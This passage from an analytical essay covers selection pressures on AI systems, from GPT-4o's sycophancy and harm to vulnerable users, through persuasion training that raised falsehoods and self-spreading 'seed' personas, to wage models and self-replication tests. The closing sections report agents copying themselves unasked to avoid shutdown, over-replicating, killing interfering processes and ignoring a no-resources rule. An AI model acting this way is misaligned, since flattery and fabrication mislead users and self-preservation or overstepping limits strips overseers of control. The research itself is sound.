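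Other parts show people correcting a fault. OpenAI removed HH within days, began adding tests for flattery to its release process, trained a successor that flattered less, and eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests. This was a breeder setting throughout. OpenAI gave HH to everyone in two days and took it away about as quickly, whereas a successful mutant spreads gradually through a population. A company that controls the default can undo a bad choice far faster than selection among independent copies could, but it can also make a bad choice for hundreds of millions of people at once.

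The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence about preferences than it looks, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o by then, and they had to pick it from a menu. Low use partly reflects OpenAI's decision to make another model the default.

People differ on whether they would reject GPT-4o's manner on reflection. The users who mocked HH clearly rejected it. But Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and many of the people who wrote them valued what they had built up with the model over a long time. Eight months is long enough to reflect, although the model's flattery may have influenced their judgment of it. The damage to vulnerable users is easier to judge.

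### What buyers can see

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper, The New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Daily user numbers don't measure this kind of harm, and may even hide it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* stresses that this is only a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. Either way, a company that measures success by how many users return will count these heavy users as successes.

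Users can only select for or against what they notice. Suppose an assistant gives its user $10 of benefit a month but also does $15 of gradual harm a month that the user never notices. A rival gives $8 of benefit a month and does no harm. Users will choose the first assistant because they compare $10 with $8. If they found out about the harm, they would compare a net loss of $5 with a gain of $8 and switch.

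Now suppose the $15 of harm falls on strangers. Users could know all about it and still prefer the first assistant. Better information can fix the problem when the harm is hidden from the buyer, but when the harm falls on others, somebody has to make the seller or the user pay for it.

The GPT-4o case shows that harms can last longer when they are harder to see. Anyone could see HH's flattery, and it lasted a few days. The effects on vulnerable people were much harder to see, even for OpenAI, which was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Altman received puzzling emails about ChatGPT's special insight in March 2025, but the safer default model did not arrive until August. Companies can look for harms that their customers miss, and OpenAI eventually did, but the market gave it little reason to look early.

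### Models trained to win an audience

The GPT-4o story has no control group, so it can't show how much competition for users contributed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the question in an experiment with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The training went as follows:

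1. The model writes two messages from the same product description, biography or article, with instructions to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different life stories, comment on the messages and choose between them.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the comments.

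The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original material to find false or misleading content. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
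| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often on social media. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although there was no mention of silicone in the product description.

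El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can sound dramatic when the starting numbers are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more out of 1,024. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much more worrying.

The link between lying and winning was also weak. Llama won more often on social media while becoming more truthful. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, although it hardly won any more often. The training may therefore have produced some falsehoods that didn't help the models win.

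Results also depended on how the researchers simulated the audience. When they described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, the models' win rates, misleading sales pitches and populism increased as before. But averaged across both models and both training methods, disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

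The researchers tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But it doesn't show that people reward lies, since fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading.

A more important limitation here is that the simulated audience saw only the finished messages, so it couldn't catch a lie, and it couldn't return a product or warn other buyers. In terms of the simple model of lax and strict agents, the experiment's design set customers' distaste for rule-breaking close to zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and might punish fabrications. The experiment is a reasonable guide to markets where buyers can't check what they are told, but a poor guide to markets where they buy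 the same product every week and soon learn whether it works.

### Prompts that users copied to one another

OpenAI decided which version of GPT-4o people got, but not which prompts they shared. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that claimed to have awakened, talked a lot about spirals and consciousness, and encouraged their users to spread the word. Lopez found them by searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand.

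Many users posted "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", longer files that let a particular persona reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. One Reddit user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an account of the same phenomenon, about 30% of the personas started projects such as spreading seeds.

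A seed needs a person to paste it and a model to run it, much as Tierra's parasites needed their neighbours' copying code. Lopez calls the personas parasitic only where they harm the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks the pattern most likely perpetuates itself without any persona intending it.

This observation is valuable, but the sampling is weak. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, and people who post publicly about their chatbot probably differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how many seeds failed to spread. Lopez links the boom in April 2025 to the GPT-4o update of 27 March and the decline in August to the model's withdrawal. The timing fits, but it would also fit if GPT-4o tended to produce these personas whether or not anyone copied a seed. Some users were upset to find "their" ideas in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the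 themes arose independently.

A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who post strange texts to help what they believe is a conscious being in trouble are acting out of misguided kindness. Another commenter replied that what spreads does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. Both can be right, since a belief that makes people copy a text adds to the text's fitness. But the first commenter is right that calling something a successful replicator explains very little unless we also know why people choose to copy it.

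To show that the text itself was under selection, researchers would need to establish three things:

- **Copying.** Seeds resemble each other because people copied them, and not because the same model wrote them all. Shared typing errors would be good evidence, since two people are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.
- **Inherited differences.** Changes in the wording persist in later copies.
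- **An effect on spread.** Some wordings lead to more copies than others, even when similar people post them in similar places.

The third is the hardest to show, because a popular account can make any text look successful. An experiment could give randomly chosen volunteers different wordings to post and count how many readers pass each one on. If 100 posts of one wording led to 120 new posts and 100 posts of another led to 80, the first would outnumber the second by about 58 to 1 after ten rounds at the same rates.

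*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's account, treats the text pattern as what spreads and the persona as its symptom, so a friendly, sincere persona could still be a symptom of a harmful pattern. The essay predicts distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public posting. A phenomenon that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Separate strains would suggest selection, but they could also arise because people with different tastes write different prompts.

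### Penalties for unsafe AI

Cowen, Boudry and Friederich all expect people to punish AIs that behave badly, and some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this. Complaints from ChatGPT's users led OpenAI to withdraw the HH update within days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had detected more content that needed flagging.

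The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. During this period OpenAI introduced alerts for parents, trained GPT-5 to recognize distress better, and added a rule against encouraging emotional reliance to its published guidelines. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter safeguards to minors. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for these changes, since some were under way before the lawsuits began. Independent experts found GPT-5 safer, including a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared it with GPT-4o.

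Legal and reputational risks can also stop companies from selling a dangerous service. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election task through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive sales practices and could apply to the invented silicone, but somebody would still have to notice the lie and complain.

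Lawsuits have the same weakness, because the victim has to show what caused the harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it is hard to prove that the chatbot harmed any one of them. Insurers face a similar difficulty. They can charge a company more after harm that leads to claims, such as an airline crash, but harm that nobody can trace doesn't lead to claims.

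Companies also weigh penalties against the rewards for getting more users. Turley sent his warning about competitive pressure in October 2025, two months after the Raine lawsuit, and complained that the safer model wasn't popular enough. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads for some users in the United States. The company promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but ad revenue gives it another reason to want people to keep coming back.

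## Competition between human workers and AI that can be copied

Employers also select AI systems, comparing them with people as well as with one another. Ordinary automation changes this competition slowly. When a textile company replaced weavers with power looms, somebody had to build every loom, and a loom could only weave. Weavers who lost their jobs could look for work that no machine could do. If an AI system can do a whole job, its owner can run more copies without training it again. The supply of such workers then grows as fast as people can provide hardware and electricity.

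### Hanson's copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how workers that can be copied would affect wages. He assumed that designing human-level AI from scratch would prove too hard, and that people would instead learn to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Such a model, which he called an upload, would have the skills of the person scanned. Its copies would need no childhood or training, so each could start work as soon as somebody paid for its hardware.

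Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and she thinks a copy's life would be worth living if it had $20,000 a year left after paying $10,000 for its hardware. She can keep agreeing to be copied until the pay drops to about $30,000. A few uploads like her are enough to bring down the wage for everyone. Many lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has gone up, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession.

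Hanson expected natural selection to act on the values of uploads. Those willing to work hard for low pay would leave the most copies, and lenders would speed this up by looking for the candidates most likely to repay. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become rarer, while those who did so recklessly would multiply for a while and then run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour whatever values gave a line of copies the highest return on its investments.

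Only part of this applies to AI. An upload has to agree to be copied, whereas the owner of an AI model can just run another copy. The price of the model's work can therefore fall as low as the cost of computing, whatever the model's attitude to hardship. Selection on values also weakens if owners decide which models to copy, although they would still prefer the ones that earn the most.

### Why wages could rise for a long time and then fall

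Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a later model in which computers affect workers in two ways. A computer that does one job well raises wages by making other jobs more valuable, but it also replaces the person who used to do that job. The first effect is larger while computers do few jobs, but the second can become larger once they do most of them.

The model's growth equation is

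$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \alpha\, g_H + \gamma\, d}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_A$ that of general technology and $g_H$ that of the human population. The rate at which computer prices fall is $d$. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much human labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to production.

Hanson sets the weights at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and assumes that technology grows by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years ($d$ is about 0.35). Output then grows by 4.3% a year. When machines can do everything people do, the weight of human labour moves to computers, so $\alpha$ becomes 0 and $\gamma$ becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, doubling output every 18 months, but wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

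The model lets people build any kind of capital instantly, so the speed of this change is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing that two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence about what happens later, because it produces rising wages as long as machines do only a small share of the jobs.

### Three more recent models

Recent work mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks that require different amounts of computing. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain difficulty at any given time. A shortage in one task limits what the others can produce, so wages are high as long as machines are plentiful for the easy tasks and people are scarce for the hard ones.

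Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. As fewer tasks need people, workers crowd into the remaining ones, until labour is no scarcer there than capital is elsewhere. In the paper's simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start, and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If the amount of capital stays fixed, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 4.6/5.6 of the tasks, or 82%. By the paper's formulas, the wage has fallen by 64% at that point, even though people still have to do the other 18% of tasks.

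New capital makes labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the paper's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, provided that some harder tasks always remain. If the tasks run out, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a scenario where machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines have learned them all, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages, but they recover from about the ninth year because a long tail of difficult tasks remains.

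Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and Restrepo shows that machines eventually do all such work. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or crafts. In both cases, wages can't exceed the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Labour's share of national income approaches zero as computing grows.

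Total wages in this model end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, their work must be worth at least that much there. The argument depends on computing and labour being the only scarce resources. If land were also scarce, workers in the zone would have to outbid the owners of data centres for it.

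*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines the case where land or energy is scarce and treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. Suppose output is proportional to $L^{0.6}K^{0.3}W^{0.1}$, where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital and $W$ is land, and AI multiplies the workforce by ten. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by 21%, because the amount of land has not changed. A 26% improvement in technology would offset that 21% fall.

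Barnett expects technology to keep up for a while, perhaps many years, but not forever, because it must eventually approach physical limits. People would then compete for land and energy with AI systems that need less to run than a person needs to live. Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Restrepo is more optimistic, partly because AI would also help people find more energy and usable land, and partly because people own land and would collect the higher rents.

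### The price of computing as a ceiling on wages

Suppose a copy of an AI system does an hour of clerical work with $1 of computing, including hardware and electricity. If anyone can buy more computing at that price, employers have no reason to pay a person more than $1 for the same work.

Suppose computing is scarce, and the computing needed for an hour of clerical work could earn $100 in drug research. Its owner would charge at least $100 to use it for clerical work, so an employer without a cheaper option would pay a clerk up to $100 for the same work. The clerk may get much less, because other clerks want the job too.

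The ceiling falls as computing capacity grows. Anyone who can charge $100 for computing that costs $1 to provide has a strong reason to build more. The new capacity goes to the most valuable uses first. When the most valuable use still without computing is worth $20, the ceiling is $20, and if enough capacity is built, the ceiling approaches $1.

Better software can lower the ceiling too. Epoch AI's research list *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, clerical work that uses $100 worth of computing would use $7.70 worth a year later. But better software also makes computing more valuable in other uses. If the same computing became ten times as valuable in drug research, the ceiling would drop only to $77.

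Computing power for the best models is likely to stay scarce for some time. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using frontier models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so if agents worked at human speed, this would match the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour jobs. The world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so computing power may stop being a limit much sooner for work those models can do.

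### What comparative advantage does and doesn't protect

Many economists would reply that people will always have something to sell, even if AI is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains from having a secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing. In the same way, people could do clerical work while AI did drug research.

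This is correct about trade. At the $100 ceiling, an owner of computing and a clerk both gain if the clerk does the paperwork for $30 and frees the machine for research. They would also both gain at $1.50 if the machine's best other use were worth $2, but a person can't live on $1.50 an hour in most rich countries. Barnett points out that comparative advantage ensures gains from trade without ensuring that people's share of them will buy food.

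Restrepo adds that people often expect comparative advantage to produce more specialization than it does. If AI did all the research and humans did all the farming, research would grow with computing while the food supply stood still. Food would become so valuable that some AI systems would switch to farming. Humans would be like a small country trading with a very large one, where the large country often makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

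People who warn that AI could replace human workers usually cite horses, which were replaced by cars and tractors even though they presumably kept a comparative advantage in something. *What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, argues that the comparison is misleading because people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. It also argues that people and AI are not perfect substitutes.

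*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes how wages could stay high even if machines could produce everything by themselves. Suppose output is $K + 2\sqrt{KL}$, where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. The first term is what machines produce alone, and the second is what people add by working with them. The wage is then $\sqrt{K/L}$. If the number of machines per worker rises from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 1 to 10, while labour's share of output drops from a third to a twelfth. This result depends on people adding something that another copy of an AI could not, and it is hard to see what that would be for routine clerical work.

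### Human service, slow adoption and ownership

Some customers want certain services to come from a person. In Hanson's growth model, if human-only services keep a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with it. Even if labour's weight suddenly dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, cutting wages to a fifth, growth at that rate would restore them in about five and a half years. Korinek and Suh likewise find that even if machines could do everything, wages could keep growing if enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, were reserved for people.

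Restrepo doubts that a human touch is worth that much, since few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because they preferred a human one. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding singer or a chess tournament, where people are partly paying for a human. Computing can't replicate those services, so its price doesn't limit what people can earn from them. Whether such work could support billions of people depends on how much the owners of AI would spend on it as their income grows, and on how many different people they would hire.

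Slow adoption gives workers more time. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is growing quickly, but most American firms use it lightly or not at all. In most models, slow adoption only postpones the fall in wages, though in Korinek and Suh's model it can prevent a fall as long as hard tasks remain, because investment has time to catch up with automation.

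Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that living standards would rise sharply even as wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Hanson had similarly argued that if uploads arrived, anyone who held shares in the lenders could stop working and get richer. He recommended diversifying one's wealth in case either uploads or AI arrived.

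This is a good answer for people who own capital. At a return of 5%, someone needs $1 million in capital to replace a salary of $50,000, and most people have far less. Returns might be much higher in a fast-growing economy, but people with nothing invested would still earn nothing from them. For these people, the answer depends on taxes and transfers, which in turn depend on governments continuing to act in their interest.

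### Jobs and productivity in 2025 and 2026

The most discussed evidence concerns young workers in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering millions of workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If both groups started at 100 and employment in the less exposed occupations rose to 110, it would be about 89 in the most exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

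The details fit with AI replacing beginners. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, and leaving out technology firms or accounting for interest rates does not eliminate it.

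*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Base pay has changed little, so the study doesn't show computing costs pulling down wages. But this isn't strong evidence that the models are wrong, because firms may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay.

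In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in national survey data from June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase. Employment in occupations exposed to AI could still fall without raising unemployment if graduates who can't get those jobs find other work.

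Evidence from France is also mixed. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. They also find that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* lists American studies that conflict even on the direction of AI's effect on employment, including one that links exposure to AI with higher employment in a sector.

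Building data centres has meanwhile increased the demand for workers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the American economy with and without the boom. In the simulation, construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the country imports most of the equipment. Construction, equipment and the accompanying stock market gains had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. National totals could therefore hide some jobs lost to AI. If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the simulated effects would roughly reverse, and faster than they had built up.

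These figures leave out any increase in what each worker produces. Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, believes that AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman estimated in July that AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. Furman also thought that perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use it well.

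Other economists disagree about the recent productivity gains and AI's role in them. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes Brynjolfsson's view that firms are starting to benefit from AI after a slow period of learning and investment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly has causes that predate generative AI.

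If copies of AI systems were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour of human labour should be rising very quickly, and it isn't. This suggests that AI is not yet doing that much of the work, but we can infer little from it about what will happen once AI can do whole jobs at many more firms. Job statistics also can't show which traits are spreading among AI systems, because an employer who hires fewer junior workers might be using a perfectly obedient AI.

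### From lost work to lost control

Step 6 of the argument needs a reason why losing work would lead to losing control, since people could lose their jobs and keep their votes. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and firms serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions lose a reason to do what people want.

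Humans could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power, as each ministry or company hands over a little more work that AI does better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which shape the rules for the economy. They think the loss could become practically irreversible.

*The economics of transformative AI*, an account of a talk by Anton Korinek, points out that the present tax system assumes that people earn wages. A government could tax data centres instead, and might collect far more money. But it would then depend for revenue on the owners of data centres instead of on millions of workers, and would have more reason to listen to the owners. Political scientists have similarly argued that states that live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

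Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. Pensioners show that people can have influence without a job. They do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers.

But both examples come from countries that still need workers. A Norwegian government that cancelled elections would face strikes and have to rely on police officers and soldiers who might refuse to obey. This reliance on workers also protects pensioners. If AI did the work of the police, the army and the civil service, a government could ignore a strike, and votes would count only as long as the people controlling the AI respected the result. Nobody has observed such a state, so any estimate of how long its institutions would last is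 conjecture.

Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's control. An assistant that explains every government budget to voters would make governments easier to monitor, and people who saw that they were losing influence could vote to stop it. How much this helps depends on whose instructions the assistant follows. AI may help governments and large companies more than ordinary citizens if they have far more computing power. Many people would then lose power to the few who own AI, although humans would still be in control, at least for a time.

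Gradual change also gives people many chances to respond, and the evidence on jobs suggests that most of the change hasn't happened yet. But noticing a problem isn't enough if each country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Here the argument relies on the same competitive pressure as Hendrycks's and has the same weakness, since countries have sometimes agreed on limits that none would have accepted alone.

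### AI that people own and AI that propagates itself

None of the wage models requires autonomous replication. In all of them, a company that runs a million copies of an AI system it owns can lower wages as much as a system that copies itself. The two cases are also alike in Hanson's growth model, where the investors who pay for a new machine recover their money either by owning it or by lending it money that it repays from its earnings.

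The breeder and ecosystem settings differ in who gets the income and who decides whether to run the next copy. In the breeder setting, people own the AI, even if the owners are few and very rich. Displaced workers lose wages, but the owners receive profits that a government can tax, and they can shut down a system that misbehaves. In the ecosystem setting, a system keeps what it earns and spends it on computing for more copies of itself, so nobody receives the profits.

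Suppose two groups of copies each earn 10% a month more than their computing costs. One pays the surplus to owners who spend it on other things, so it stays the same size. The other spends it all on new copies and is more than three times as large after a year. If both groups were free to use their surplus this way, selection would favour the one that gave people nothing. This is selfish behaviour in the evolutionary sense. Hanson expected something similar of uploads, though uploads would at least have started with human values.

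Self-propagating AI has no automatic advantage over AI that people own, because an owner could also reinvest every dollar and grow just as quickly. Self-propagating AI also needs a way to hold money and rent hardware. AI systems generally can't own property in their own name, so they must rely on a person or company willing to act for them, or use hardware without permission.

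## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

An AI system that propagated itself without an owner would have to find hardware and set up its copies there. Researchers have tested since 2023 whether AI agents can do this. A complete test of autonomous replication would show that an agent can:

1. obtain its model's weights and its own scaffold,
2. find a computer able to run them and gain the use of it,
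3. get a working copy running there that no longer needs the original, and
4. do all of this again from the copy.

The third condition rules out an easier, weaker kind of copying, in which an agent starts a second scaffold that sends its requests to the same model. Both scaffolds stop working when someone switches that model off. Without the fourth condition, there is only one generation of copies, and natural selection needs many generations.

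Some tests measure whether an agent is able to copy itself when told to. Others measure whether it tends to copy itself unasked when put in a situation where copying might be useful. The argument from selection requires the ability but not necessarily the tendency, because a person could give the first instruction and each copy could pass it on to the next.

### Testing the steps one at a time

The early tests divided replication into separate tasks. In 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation group METR tested agents on tasks such as starting a rented cloud computer, moving a small open-weight model onto it and running an agent there. This description comes from a later Fudan University study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar tasks to their own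 models in 2024 and early 2025, and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones.

The most systematic test is RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources and model weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. This is a low bar, since a 7% success rate per try would be enough to clear it.

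Scores on separate tasks are also a poor guide to how often an agent can complete the whole process. If an agent manages each of four steps 80% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, it completes all four in only 41% of attempts. It might do better if it can notice a failed step and repeat it, and the only way to find out is to test the steps together.

### Whole copies, with access supplied

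Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. They announced in the title of their first paper, in December 2024, that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". A larger study by Pan and colleagues followed in March 2025 and covered 32 models, nearly all small enough to run on a few graphics processors. The team chose mainly open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's server.

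The researchers told each agent to copy itself into a second, isolated environment on the same server and start the copy running. The agent had its own weights and code on disk, a command line, and the login details it needed to request the second environment. The researchers gave it no directions for making the copy and deliberately left some necessary software off its list of requirements. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model and the copied agent program were both running at the end and answered a greeting.

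Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The two best, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often (correlation 0.69). Some agents shut down other programs that interfered with their attempts.

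Each model had only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the count of eleven is probably too low. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. The study is good evidence that these agents could install themselves on a machine they were allowed to use. It doesn't show that they could have found one themselves, and the copies were not asked to make further copies.

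### Copying without being told to

Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent doing an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. These cases show that agents can do this, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure agents' tendency to copy themselves under realistic workloads. They had agents run an online service on a cluster of computers. In one scenario, the agent had to reduce the load from requests that were arriving too fast. Adding copies of itself was a legitimate solution, and three were enough, so the researchers counted how often an agent made more than three. In the other scenario, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept reducing the number of copies. The researchers tested each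 model ten times per scenario, and no prompt mentioned copying.

The paper's headline result is that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. The tests covered 18 models in 21 configurations, because three models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. In the overload scenario, 14 of the 21 configurations made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. In the other scenario, the numbers were 11 and eight.

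A model's behaviour in one scenario was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made too many copies in every overload trial and in none of the trials where copies were disappearing. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many under overload but did so in 90% of the other trials. This looks more like different judgments about how to do a job than a fixed drive to replicate. An engineer might likewise waste resources by starting ten servers when three would do, without trying to take over the cluster. The test also gave agents a reason to spread. Their instructions made continuous availability the primary mission, and the researchers defined success in the second scenario as setting up a separate service that the automatic process couldn't reach.

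In a further experiment, researchers told agents that they were not permitted to use any of the cluster's resources. The OpenAI model o4-mini then made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten trials. When the prompt added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. *Agent Matrix* interprets this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can weaken its obedience, but a difference of one trial is very weak evidence. When agents ran on closed models, their copies contained only the agent's code and settings and still used the same remote model.

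All four researchers on that study work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and had contributed to its July 2025 risk report. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the report found that even leading models struggled to replicate themselves reliably, and often failed when they had to install software on unfamiliar systems. It also rated 17 models on cyber attacks, and none completed an attack from start to finish against modern defences. Zhang and colleagues cite this report and its 2026 update for the view that tests of ability are not enough to measure the risk.

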